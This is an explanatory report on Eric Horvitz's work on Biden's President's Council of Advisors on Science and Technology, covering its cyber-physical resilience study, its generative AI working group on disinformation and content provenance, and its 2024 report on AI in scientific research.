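# Eric Horvitz on President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

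## Horvitz's appointment in 2021 and how the council worked

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the U.S. president on science and technology policy. Its members are scientists, engineers and executives, nearly all from outside the federal government. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist and Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer, served on it under President Joe Biden from September 2021 until the administration ended in January 2025. He co-led the council's study of how to keep power, water and other basic services running when their computers fail. From May 2023 he also belonged to its working group on generative AI, meaning AI systems trained on large data sets to produce outputs such as text, images, video or molecules.

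### A council that could only advise

The council descends from a committee that President Eisenhower set up in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and later presidents have redesigned it. Biden created his version on January 27, 2021, through Executive Order 14007 (White House, *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2021). Its members advised him on science, technology and innovation, and on the scientific information needed for policy in areas such as health, energy and national security. They could ask agencies for information and had to respond when the president or the science adviser asked for advice. They could not fund programs, write rules or instruct agencies. They were unpaid, apart from travel expenses, and the Department of Energy covered the council's running costs.

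Biden first capped the membership at 26. He raised the cap to 32 on September 13, 2021, according to PCAST's archived list of its documents. Nine days later, the White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) announced a council of 30. Three of the 30 were co-chairs: Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Caltech; Maria Zuber, a planetary scientist at MIT; and Eric Lander, the president's science adviser. Lander was a member of the cabinet, and Arati Prabhakar, who later took over his seat as co-chair, also ran the White House science office. So the outside advisers always had a senior White House official among their leaders, and Biden's order required them to consult that official before creating a working group.

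The order was set to expire after two years unless the president extended it, which Biden did. In January 2025, President Trump revoked it with his own order, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025).

### Horvitz's seat

The White House introduced Horvitz as a leading AI researcher who also studied the technology's effects on society and had previously led Microsoft Research. Other council members from large technology companies included William Dally, chief scientist at the chip designer Nvidia, Lisa Su, who ran its competitor AMD, and Phil Venables, chief information security officer at Google Cloud.

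Horvitz had advised the federal government on AI before his appointment. His website lists his service on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress commissioned and which published its final report in March 2021, and his testimony in 2016 at what he calls the first congressional hearing on AI. He was also founding chair of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit through which companies and other organizations share practices for responsible AI. In May 2022, eight months into his term, he testified about AI and cybersecurity to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, a subject close to that of his later PCAST study.

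### What the law opens to the public

PCAST was a federal advisory committee, subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires such committees to announce their meetings in the Federal Register, let the public attend and file statements, keep detailed minutes, and make their reports and papers available for inspection. The government can close all or part of a meeting only on grounds that Congress has listed, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, and must give the reason in writing. The president doesn't have to agree with a committee's public report, but the act calls for the president to tell Congress within a year what action will follow or why none will.

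PCAST's working groups could meet in private. Federal regulations generally allow this when a subgroup reports to its parent committee rather than directly to the government, and Biden authorized PCAST's ad hoc groups on those terms, to "provide preliminary information directly to the PCAST." Outsiders can therefore read what Horvitz told the full council in a public session, but they can't see which paragraphs he drafted or who argued with him about them. This accounts for much of the difficulty in judging his personal influence.

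### From working group to president

The study of cyber-physical resilience that Horvitz led with Venables shows the whole procedure. A cyber-physical system is a physical system, such as a power grid or a water plant, that relies on computers for sensing, control or communication. It is resilient if it keeps running, perhaps at reduced capacity, after losing some of its functions.

The council created the working group in March 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Presidential council approves recommendations for cyber-physical resilience*, and asked for public input at the start, according to ExecutiveGov's *PCAST Launches Working Group to Boost Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Seven of the group's eleven members sat on the council. The four from outside included Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and Georgianna Shea, a technologist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies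 (FDD), a research institute in Washington.

The group then spent most of a year consulting experts. Its final report, PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), names nearly 90, from agencies, utilities, trade associations, universities and companies. One was Jen Easterly, director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to which the group later assigned most of the work it proposed. The council said that these experts had not reviewed drafts and that talking to PCAST did not imply endorsement.

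On January 18, 2024, Horvitz and Venables presented the results to the full council in a session that the White House streamed online. The public could see the slides, also titled *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) and marked as a draft, but the report did not come out until weeks later. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list every member then serving except Prabhakar, and the 27 listed all came from outside the government.

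Horvitz presented the principles behind the study and the recommendations on performance goals and research, and Venables presented the recommendations on agencies and company executives. Jonathan Levin, an economist at Stanford, asked whether publishing measures of weakness would help attackers. Horvitz answered that the group assumed adversaries already knew about the gaps, and that resilience is itself a deterrent. Lisa Cooper, a physician at Johns Hopkins, asked what the recommendations would cost, and Venables said this was hard to say because private owners would bear much of the expense. The council then voted unanimously to accept the report. Public comment came after the vote. PCAST's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Agenda* (2024) lists ten minutes for it at the end of the afternoon, after this report and another on greenhouse gases.

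PCAST sent the report to Biden on February 27, 2024. The council signed the covering letter as a body and took sole responsibility for the findings. Horvitz is listed as co-lead of the working group, which is good evidence that he shaped the study but doesn't show that he wrote any particular sentence.

### The problem and the proposed remedies

The council based its argument on past failures. In 2021 a ransomware attack hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey. The pipeline still worked, but the operators did not understand how far the damage might reach, so they shut down 5,500 miles of it for four days. In January 2023 a federal system for sending safety notices to pilots failed without any attack, delaying about 9,000 flights. The usual response to such an event is to reinforce the part that broke. The council thought this often made matters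 worse, because people then trust the reinforced part more and connect more things to it.

Its alternative was to accept that parts will fail and to limit what happens next. There is some simple arithmetic behind this. The share of time that a system is available equals

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. Take a pump that fails every 1,000 hours and needs 10 hours of repair: it is available 99.0 percent of the time. Doubling the time between failures brings that to 99.5 percent, and so does halving the repair time. The council judged that in many large, widely distributed systems faster recovery is the better route.

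The council therefore called for performance goals, which it wanted CISA to work out with each sector. Some would limit harm to the public, for example that no more than 50,000 people should lose water or electricity for more than seven days. Others would limit how far any single failure can spread between systems. The council believed that most existing measures only count past incidents. It proposed ten "leading indicators" of readiness, measured before anything goes wrong, to show whether an operator could meet such goals. They include the time needed to rebuild a system from nothing, the ability to run it by hand, the effect of losing the internet, and the average damage from each single point of failure.

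Companies would report on these indicators voluntarily at first, and their individual results would stay confidential. This looks like the weakest part of the plan. The council conceded that the best-defended sectors have arguably been those with regulators, and it wanted CISA to seek legislation on disclosure. Its model was the Toxics Release Inventory, where publishing factories' emissions has shamed them into cutting pollution, but reporting to that inventory is mandatory.

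The most novel proposal was a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, a classified map of the country's infrastructure that would let analysts find hidden dependencies before an enemy did. Horvitz said at the January session that experts had told the group that adversaries probably understood American infrastructure better than Americans did. The breakdown of Change Healthcare, a payments company, supports the proposal. It disrupted American health care that winter, but the company was not on CISA's list of fewer than 500 organizations whose failure could do national damage. Easterly described the list at a panel on March 13, 2024, recorded in FDD's *Fortifying Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024).

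The council also wanted more staff and clearer powers for the "sector risk management agencies," the departments that look after particular kinds of infrastructure, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water. It asked for a stronger Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, and for chief executives to take part in sector planning themselves. It suggested that agencies identify the few technology suppliers, including cloud services, on which a whole sector depends, and demand more of those suppliers. Horvitz and Venables both worked for such companies, so this advice, at least, did not obviously favor their employers.

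AI takes up little of the main text. The council called it useful to both attackers and defenders, and argued that defenders should adopt it quickly rather than rely on keeping it from attackers. An appendix predicts that hostile states and criminals will use AI to design multi-step attacks "at an unprecedented pace," and calls for a dedicated, high-priority study of the technology and of what adversaries could do with it. It praises Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and suggests that agencies assessing AI risks in their sectors also look at how AI could make infrastructure more resilient. The appendix also cites Horvitz's 2022 Senate testimony and commends the work of the National Security Commission on AI and the Partnership on AI, so his earlier work clearly influenced it.

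At the FDD panel, Horvitz connected AI to the observatory more directly than the council had. He said he wanted the observatory partly because AI systems were appearing that could take in a large body of information and reason across sectors in ways a typical analyst or adversary could not. He wanted the government to get ahead of that with its own store of knowledge.

### What the government took up

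Officials on a panel welcomed the report. Easterly called the pages on leading indicators her favorite part and said that much of the observatory resembled what CISA's National Risk Management Center was already building. But only one recommendation led to a documented step by the government.

PCAST had called for a national research plan, and on August 27, 2024, an interagency body set up a committee to write one, under the National Science and Technology Council's *Charge to the Fast-Track Action Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience* (2024). The charge quotes PCAST's recommendation and sets a deadline of late June 2025 for the final draft. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, says the committee was a response to PCAST. The National Science Foundation's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Request for Information* (2024) asked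 for public comments that September and said the plan would be released in 2025. NITRD has posted the comments, but its page on the committee lists no finished plan, and none appears to have come out elsewhere.

Another apparent success is harder to credit to the council. On April 30, 2024, two months after the report, Biden issued a memorandum that made CISA the national coordinator for infrastructure security (Congressional Research Service, *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, 2024). PCAST had wanted CISA in that role, but it knew when it wrote the report that a new policy was coming, and Easterly pointed out in March that the role was already in statute.

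There is no public sign that anyone built the observatory, although a classified system might leave none. Conditions for PCAST's other proposals got worse after the change of administration. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework that had let companies and agencies discuss infrastructure in confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and a replacement was still under consideration in early 2026. PCAST's plans for sector councils had depended on such discussions. CISA had also lost about 30 percent of its staff by the start of 2026. Mark Montgomery of FDD, an expert whom the working group had consulted, told Cybersecurity Dive that the cuts would "hurt in every area."

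## The generative AI working group and disinformation, April to October 2023

President Biden met the council to discuss AI on April 4, 2023, in the State Dining Room of the White House. Reporters heard about four minutes of the meeting. According to the White House transcript, Biden said that AI could help with disease and climate change, and that he wanted to talk about guardrails against bias and disinformation. He said companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that the rest of the meeting was private. There is no public record of what Horvitz or the other members told Biden.

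### The group and its five questions

PCAST launched its working group on generative AI on May 13. Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, led it. The other members were Horvitz, Dally, Su, Venables, Levin, the Berkeley physicist Saul Perlmutter and William Press, a computational scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Four of the nine worked for Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD or Google, which all had a large stake in AI. Horvitz was already co-leading the cyber-physical study. He had probably been thinking about fake media for longer than anyone else in the group.

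The PCAST announcement praised generative AI for helping to design drugs and write computer code, then warned that it could "threaten democracy by making it difficult for citizens to understand events." It invited the public to send in ideas of up to five pages by August 1, and especially welcomed answers to five questions:

- How can people get verifiable, trustworthy information, and be certain that a piece of media really comes from its claimed source?
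- How should the country deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe?
- What technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
- How can the country keep AI-generated noise from drowning out the public's contact with elected representatives?
- How can everyone, including leaders in science, politics, industry and education, learn to identify AI-generated misinformation, impersonation and manipulation?

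All five questions are about trust and manipulation. None covers jobs, privacy or scientific research, although the announcement mentioned all three. When Tao publicized the group, he wrote that its initial focus was countering AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that depict something that did not happen). He added that the group wanted to do this without sacrificing free speech and might ask about other aspects of generative AI later.

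### What the panels heard in May

On May 19, at a public meeting in San Diego, the council heard one panel on AI in science and another on its effects on society. On the second panel, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, described an experiment directly relevant to the question about elected representatives.

Kreps and her colleague Douglas Kriner had run the experiment in 2020. They chose six issues, including gun control, policing and reproductive rights, and had students write letters to legislators from the left and the right on each. They then gave 12 of these letters to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, as examples for writing more. A program alternated between human and AI letters and sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators, about five each, according to the researchers' account for Brookings. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference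 between AI chatbots and human constituents* reported that the researchers had first called about 30 legislators' offices to ask how much email the offices received, so that the letters would not look like spam.

The PCAST minutes give no figures for the replies and record only that Kreps called the response rate low. The more important result is that the offices answered the AI letters almost as often as the students' letters. A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed a letter, since an office may send a standard answer to anything that looks like constituent mail. But a flood of letters could distort the staff's impression of what voters want even if no single letter persuaded anyone. As a precedent, Kreps said that only 6 percent of the comments the Federal Communications Commission received when it asked for views on net neutrality were unique. She suggested that people call their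 representatives instead of emailing, and that offices could use language models to pick out inauthentic messages.

Later evidence on direct persuasion is more reassuring. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports this finding from a field experiment. The finding is relevant to the second of the five questions, about manipulating citizens' beliefs, but much less so to the fourth.

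Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, warned the council about a feedback loop. As language models write more of the posts and articles online, their mistakes and biases spread. Developers then train new models on that text, and those models learn the same errors. Acemoglu wanted models that could show their sources and rate the reliability of their answers, but he thought any such rating would itself be unreliable without knowledge of where the information came from.

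This was close to Horvitz's field. The minutes list him as present but summarize only the speakers' talks, not the members' questions, so they don't show whether he took up the point. In a closed session during the same meeting, the council discussed its April conversation with Biden.

### Horvitz's work on deepfakes

Eight months before the panels, Horvitz had predicted two new kinds of deepfake in *On the Horizon* (2022). One, the "interactive" deepfake, impersonates someone live, for example on a video call. Horvitz imagined software that looks like its target and nods, laughs and greets people, with a human operator ready to take over when the conversation gets difficult. Such a fake could join a call just long enough to vote on a proposal.

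A "compositional" deepfake is a set of fakes, some falsely dated, that a propagandist arranges around real events to tell a persuasive false history. Horvitz pointed to a case that needed no deepfakes. In November 2021 a Russian television series posted to YouTube claimed that U.S.-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing bioweapons, but few people noticed. When Russia invaded the following February, ten news sites under Russian control or influence simultaneously cited the claim as a known finding from the year before.

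The paper is a forecast and reports no experiments. Its prediction about live impersonation has held up well. As of January 2026, Microsoft still expected to see compositional deepfakes but had not documented any.

Horvitz did not think software for spotting fakes would solve the problem. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each program learns from the other, so improving the detector also makes the fakes more convincing. He expected that neither software nor people would be able to recognize these fakes reliably. He put more hope in content provenance, a verifiable record of a piece of media's origin and edit history.

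He had helped develop that approach. A Microsoft Research team he led built an early system for certifying news media, and the work contributed to the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The PCAST group also consulted specialists in provenance and deepfakes from the University of California, Berkeley, and from the BBC, Microsoft and Adobe, which were all founding members of C2PA. Much of the expert advice therefore came from people who already favored C2PA's approach.

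### A news photo, signed and then copied

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that follows the C2PA standard. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the hash into a "manifest" along with claims such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who receives the photo can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the image since the key's holder signed it.

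That does not prove that the street was flooded, because the photographer could have pointed the camera at a screen. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that Horvitz co-wrote, stresses that valid provenance does not prove that content is true, and that a viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the photo. If the editing software supports the standard, it records the changes, computes a new hash and signs the new version. Readers can then see who vouches for the edited photo and what the editor changed. If the software does not support the standard, the old hash no longer matches, and even a harmless crop fails the check, as a malicious forgery would.

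A reader then takes a screenshot and posts it. The screenshot is a new file with no manifest, so the original's signature can't be used to verify it. The missing signature doesn't show that the picture is fake either, because most genuine pictures never had one.

An invisible watermark may survive the screenshot because it is a signal in the pixels themselves. Developers mostly use watermarks to mark AI-generated content, but a newspaper could also add one to a real photo. The watermark usually carries an identification number that a checking tool can use to find the original manifest in a database. The hash in that manifest belongs to the newspaper's file and will not match the screenshot, so the tool can identify the picture's likely source but can't confirm that the picture is unaltered. Young and colleagues would generally keep such uncertain matches from the public and leave them to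 investigators.

Detectors check an image for statistical traces that AI generation tends to leave, and estimate how likely it is that AI was involved. They need no cooperation from the image's maker, so they are useful against forgers who add no watermark, but their estimates are based on the pixels alone, without a record of the image's origin.

### Objections from outside

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, made the strongest comment against compulsory provenance in its *Comments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023). It called voluntary signing an impressive way for newspapers and human rights groups to show that their pictures are real. But it argued that a legal requirement would prevent people from sharing lawful images if they lacked the tools, did not know about them or did not want to use them.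 Some people would be in danger if anyone could trace a picture back to them. The group also expected heavy restrictions on altered media to conflict with the First Amendment, since artists, satirists and researchers alter images too.

The working group supported watermarks on AI output, with reservations. People who want to deceive can use open-source models that add no watermark, or remove a watermark from text with paraphrasing software. The group still thought watermarks would help identify a good deal of AI content.

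Accountable Tech (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, did not consider voluntary pledges a substitute for executive action and laws. It wanted the administration to push AI developers, online platforms and publishers toward common standards for watermarks and provenance, and suggested ways to verify official government messages. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was most concerned that a deepfake of a candidate could go viral just before an election.

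The privacy objection has a partial answer, since a signature needs to identify a trusted device or publisher but doesn't always have to name the photographer. Horvitz wrote in 2022 that watermarking should allow anonymous publication, and Microsoft has since released an open-source prototype that hides a signer's identity while keeping the signature verifiable. The problem remains in practice. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs her editing software, and later wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. The software's provenance data could expose her, even though she never used AI.

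Lawmakers have also partly avoided the compulsion that the Center for Democracy & Technology feared. California will require makers of cameras and phones to offer provenance from 2028, but users will be able to decline it. They may still feel social pressure to accept it. Young and colleagues expect that as signed media become common, people may grow suspicious of anything unsigned, including genuine recordings of human rights abuses.

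### Provenance in 2026

Signing and watermarking have spread quickly. By January 2026 Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon had released phones or cameras that support C2PA. In September Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro would be able to sign photo data at capture. Gregory (2026), who had argued for such features at WITNESS for more than a decade, welcomed this in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. Williams (2026) reports in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* that the French AI company now adds an invisible watermark and signed C2PA data where the file format allows. Mistral's own app does this by default, but developers who build on its models have to turn it on.

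Laws are prompting some of this. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required generative AI providers to mark their output so that software can detect it. California set the same month for its own rules on AI providers to take effect, and from January 2027 it will require large platforms to show users the provenance data that content carries.

The Microsoft report, which Horvitz's office commissioned, is the fullest account of how far these methods can be trusted. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (an approximate hash for finding similar images). Only 20 justified high confidence. In all of those, the checker had found a valid manifest, either attached to the file or through a watermark, and the manifest's hash matched the file.

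They also described ways to use the system to discredit real photos and pass off fake ones as real. A propagandist can take a real photo of an embarrassing event, make a trivial change with an AI tool and let the tool accurately record the edit. A crude checker then labels the photo as AI-generated, and the public dismisses it. A propagandist can also take a screen capture of an AI image and use a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photo. Showing viewers which part of an image changed helps against the first trick, and withdrawing trust from stolen certificates helps against the second once someone has noticed the theft. Ordinary cameras that sign pictures offline are easier to attack, and the report calls for secure hardware inside them.

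California wants the marks on AI content to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as feasible. Young and colleagues say this is not feasible, because skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks and novices can remove visible ones. These admissions have some credibility because Microsoft helped create the technology. When The Decoder, a technology news site, reviewed the study, it was still unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

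### The September meeting and the executive order

Biden met the council again on September 27, 2023, at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023) lists 14 participants. Horvitz was the only one of the working group's four technology executives to attend. Biden spoke for nine minutes, and the press then had to leave.

The two topics were AI and health care. According to the White House transcript, Biden said that AI could transform research and that he looked forward to hearing more about it. He noted that 15 companies had begun to carry out voluntary safety commitments, including watermarks on AI-generated images, and said he was going to "take executive action" that fall.

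Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests, and directed agencies to work on issues including privacy, civil rights and the labor market. It also required agencies that fund life sciences research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The order started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data.

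Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate content, track its provenance, detect synthetic content, and label it with watermarks or other marks. The department also had to examine how to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance for federal agencies on labeling and authenticating their own content was to follow. The order did not require private companies to watermark anything.

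Biden gave PCAST a different assignment, which did not include disinformation. It had 180 days to report publicly on what AI could do for research into major societal and global challenges, what might hinder its use, and how scientists could use it responsibly.

The timing makes it plausible that the council shaped the order. Council members discussed AI with Biden in April and September, and the order's provisions on provenance, watermarks and detection match the questions that the working group had put to the public. Prabhakar, the council's co-chair inside the White House, was also well placed to pass its ideas along. According to the PCAST minutes, she recounted the year at a meeting in April 2024, mentioning a meeting between the council and Biden and then a series of White House actions that led up to the order. She did not credit the council with any of the order's provisions.

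The same ideas could have reached the order by other routes. Seven AI companies, including Microsoft, had promised the White House in July to develop watermarks or similar technology for audio and visual content. Biden had decided to issue an executive order before the closed part of the September meeting began, so that discussion could at most have affected its details. Nothing public connects Horvitz or the council to a particular clause, though the private advice may have mattered a good deal.

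The order gave the working group, which had begun with disinformation, a deadline for a report on scientific research. The council's list of publications includes no report on disinformation, so if the group agreed on answers to its five questions, the council did not publish them as a report.

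## The April 2024 report on AI in scientific research

Biden's order had asked what AI could do for research on major societal and global challenges, and the working group kept to that question. Its report, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), leaves AI's effects on national security, jobs, education and the authenticity of images and video to other work under the order. The group's slides for the council, also titled *Supercharging Research* (2024), call these effects "beyond the scope of this report." The group's first subject was disinformation, and some of that concern remains in the advice that scientists permanently label synthetic data (data generated by software) so that nobody mistakes it for real observations.

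John Banovetz, chief technology officer of the manufacturer 3M, had joined the original nine members by then. Tao and Greene presented the group's work at a one-hour online meeting on April 23, 2024. The PCAST minutes list all 28 council members as present and record a unanimous vote to accept the report. One member of the public spoke for two minutes after the vote. The report came out on April 29, according to the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024). That was two days after the order's 180-day deadline, which fell on a Saturday.

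### Three ways AI changes research

Tao told the council that AI helps scientists find candidate solutions, speed up simulations and analyze new kinds of data.

His first example of finding candidates was the search for new materials. Researchers at private companies had used AI to design millions of them, and predicted that nearly half a million were stable enough that a laboratory might be able to make them. A laboratory that made and tested ten a day would need about 137 years to get through half a million. Researchers therefore also need a way to pick out the materials with useful properties, which the council expected future AI systems to provide.

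Tao's summary at the meeting was less careful. According to the minutes, he said AI had predicted millions of stable materials that a laboratory could synthesize automatically. The published report supports a much weaker claim, since most of the materials were only designs.

Greene was more skeptical than either. When Arnold asked how scientists would verify AI's suggestions about materials, Greene said that humans had to be involved at every step. She added that nobody in her field believed that the discoveries of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would help identify new materials. The report's figures come from DeepMind's work. Greene's field is correlated electron materials, in which electrons strongly influence one another. These include many superconductors, which conduct electricity with little or no loss. Her doubt therefore applied to the greatest hopes in the materials chapter of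 her own group's report, which were that superconductors could lead to cheaper MRI scans and levitating trains.

Greene's remark is a secondhand account of colleagues' opinions, paraphrased in minutes, and she offered no data. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because a stable material is one that won't readily break down into other compounds, and stability doesn't establish whether it superconducts. The council acknowledged that researchers had never designed a superconductor predictively and had found essentially all of them by trial and error. Greene suggested interviewing scientists about their successful hunches, then using AI to search the literature for similar materials. Tao agreed that laboratory experiments were the final arbiter. The report should have mentioned the skepticism of Greene's colleagues but did not.

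The council's example from antibiotic research was stronger. Researchers used AI to screen many molecules and found one that worked against a wide range of bacteria, including some that resist existing drugs.

AI can speed up simulations, such as those used in weather forecasting. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates, in many small steps, how conditions at each point change. The National Weather Service's global model runs four times a day, forecasts up to 16 days ahead and has grid points about 13 kilometers apart. An AI model learns from past data how weather tends to develop, so it can skip most of the step-by-step calculations. The council described one that produces a week-long global forecast in seconds, with accuracy comparable to conventional models. But its grid points are farther apart, at 31 kilometers, and it needs a conventional model to supply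 the starting conditions.

Speed is even more useful in climate research. The council described a leading conventional model that would need weeks on a supercomputer to simulate one possible decade, so researchers can run it only a few times. If a catastrophic flood happens in 1 percent of plausible futures, three runs would miss it 97 percent of the time, but 1,000 runs would produce it about ten times, enough for a rough estimate of the risk. The council expected AI to let researchers simulate hundreds or thousands of outcomes by adding local detail to coarse simulations. It went too far in predicting that extreme weather would no longer catch people "unprepared and off guard," because a city with an excellent forecast can still have weak flood defenses.

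The council's example of new kinds of data came from social science. Surveys measure income fairly well, but they are slow and less able to capture people's pride in their work or how a community functions. A language model could sort large numbers of social media posts in which people describe their towns, and researchers could compare the results with income or life expectancy. The council gave no figures for how accurate such measurements are, which makes this the most speculative of the three uses. It warned that AI cannot correct for biased data. For example, people who post about their town are not a random sample of its residents. Horvitz suggested at the meeting that AI could find the groups that a data set leaves out. That would help researchers notice the problem, but they would still have to collect the missing data.

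### Five findings and their recommendations

The council's most expensive recommendation was about access to AI. The council found that the largest AI models often belonged to companies that let only select researchers use them, so other scientists could not easily check or build on the results. It also feared an "AI monoculture" in which research depends on very few providers or designs and misses better answers.

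The report's remedy was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan for shared computing power and data that Biden's order had moved to a pilot. NAIRR would also offer models, technical support, and a secure area for sensitive work. In 2023, a federal task force had estimated that NAIRR would need about $500 million a year for six years. The two-year pilot that began on January 24, 2024, was much smaller. It ran on donated resources, and Congress had not appropriated dedicated money for NAIRR. The council wanted the government to expand the pilot quickly to the task force's scale, and Greene said that Congress should fund NAIRR fully.

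Even then, NAIRR would have been small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that American industry was investing in AI research. The council saw particular promise in using it to develop smaller models that need less computing. Andrea Goldsmith, an engineer at Princeton, said that writing proposals for computing time is hard and could shut out the researchers NAIRR was supposed to help. Horvitz said that the pilot gave priority to regions that usually lack computing power. Tao thought that pretrained scientific models would eventually help too, because researchers could adapt them with far less computing.

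The second finding was that AI research needs good data, much of which the government already has. The council asked federal agencies to give approved researchers secure access to more of it. Declassified military satellite images could help predict wildfires, for example, and health records could help prevent medical errors. To protect privacy, an agency can add a small random number to each count before releasing it. This barely changes a statistic about a million people, but makes it harder to work out whether a particular person is in the data. The council conceded that no such method gives absolute privacy. It also wanted agencies to enforce their rules on sharing data from research they fund, and to extend those rules to AI models trained on the data.

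The council also found that AI is well suited to joint work by universities, companies and government laboratories. It asked funding agencies to reconsider how they work with industry and which researchers they can support. Companies could contribute computing power and expertise to projects such as a shared scientific database. The partners would need to agree on intellectual property rights and licensing at the start, and make sure the companies' commercial incentives fit the project's public goals.

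The fourth finding was that careless use of AI could fill a scientific field with biased or unrepeatable results. The council asked agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to keep funding research on trustworthy AI, including standard tests of accuracy and fairness. It also recommended that funding agencies consider requiring a "responsible AI use plan" from grant applicants. A team using AI to choose drug candidates, for instance, might explain how it would protect patients' data, who would supervise the automated steps, and what it would do if the software proposed a toxic compound. Agencies would supply lists of major risks and model procedures to keep the plans from becoming a heavy burden.

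The slides had put this more strongly, saying that agencies "should require" the plans. The published wording left the choice to the agencies.

The council wanted researchers to check AI's output against something outside the model, such as an experiment, a clinical trial or a conventional simulation. William Press was more relaxed about this at the meeting. He said he had asked a language model to write code for analyzing census data, then asked how to check the results for bias, and it wrote code for that too. This is useful, but the council's advice is safer because a model checking its own work may miss the same problems it missed when writing it.

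Finally, the council found that people and AI work best together, because AI can search enormous data sets while people can draw conclusions from far less data. It asked funding agencies to support experiments with AI-assisted research without making them compulsory. It also suggested that universities and journals give scientists more credit for work such as building a good data set. *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) highlighted the council's view that AI should support people and not replace them. Perlmutter worried that AI could help people produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question, a mistake that graduate students take years to learn to avoid.

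### Horvitz's remarks at the meeting

The minutes record several comments by Horvitz, sometimes under the name "Horwitz." He said that scientists must take responsibility for using AI well and looking for possible harms, whether or not a model is open source. The principle is sound but harder to follow with a closed model, because scientists who can't examine the model or its training data have fewer ways to find its flaws.

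Horvitz also said that the White House science office, the National Security Council and NIST would give their views on new tools for screening DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence resembles a known toxin or virus. AI can make this harder by designing a protein that does similar damage but has an unfamiliar sequence, which a search for close matches may miss. The report calls for screening and monitoring to prevent biological threats, but none of its five recommendations is about DNA orders.

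Near the end of the discussion, he asked the people who build AI models to find out what scientists need from them. He said research requires well-calibrated confidence and attribution. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Attribution means that a scientist can trace a model's conclusion to the information behind it. A chemist with both could decide which of a model's suggestions to test first and read the experiments behind them.

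### The statement on scientific integrity

Horvitz made the same two demands in a statement that he signed with 23 other experts. The statement, *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI* (Blau, Cerf and colleagues, 2024), appeared on May 21, four weeks after the council's vote. It came out of retreats that the signatories attended in November 2023 and February 2024, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI in Research Recommendations Released by Experts Convened by NAS-APPC-Sunnylands*. For these retreats, Horvitz and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, prepared a survey of the field, *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

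The statement sets out five principles: disclose the use of AI and credit sources, verify AI output, label AI-generated data, attend to ethics and equity, and keep monitoring AI's effects with public involvement. The council's report includes much of this too. Perlmutter and Press also signed the statement, so the overlap doesn't show that Horvitz in particular brought these ideas to the council.

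The two documents differ mainly in their recommendations for AI developers. The council addressed its recommendations mostly to the government and research institutions. Blau, Horvitz and their colleagues also made requests of developers that would impose costs on Horvitz's own employer. They called on developers to publish details of their models, including the training data, to say when a model cannot properly credit its sources, and to keep old models in long-term archives. The council had advised scientists to report which version of a model they used, but that is little help to someone repeating a study if the company has since withdrawn that version.

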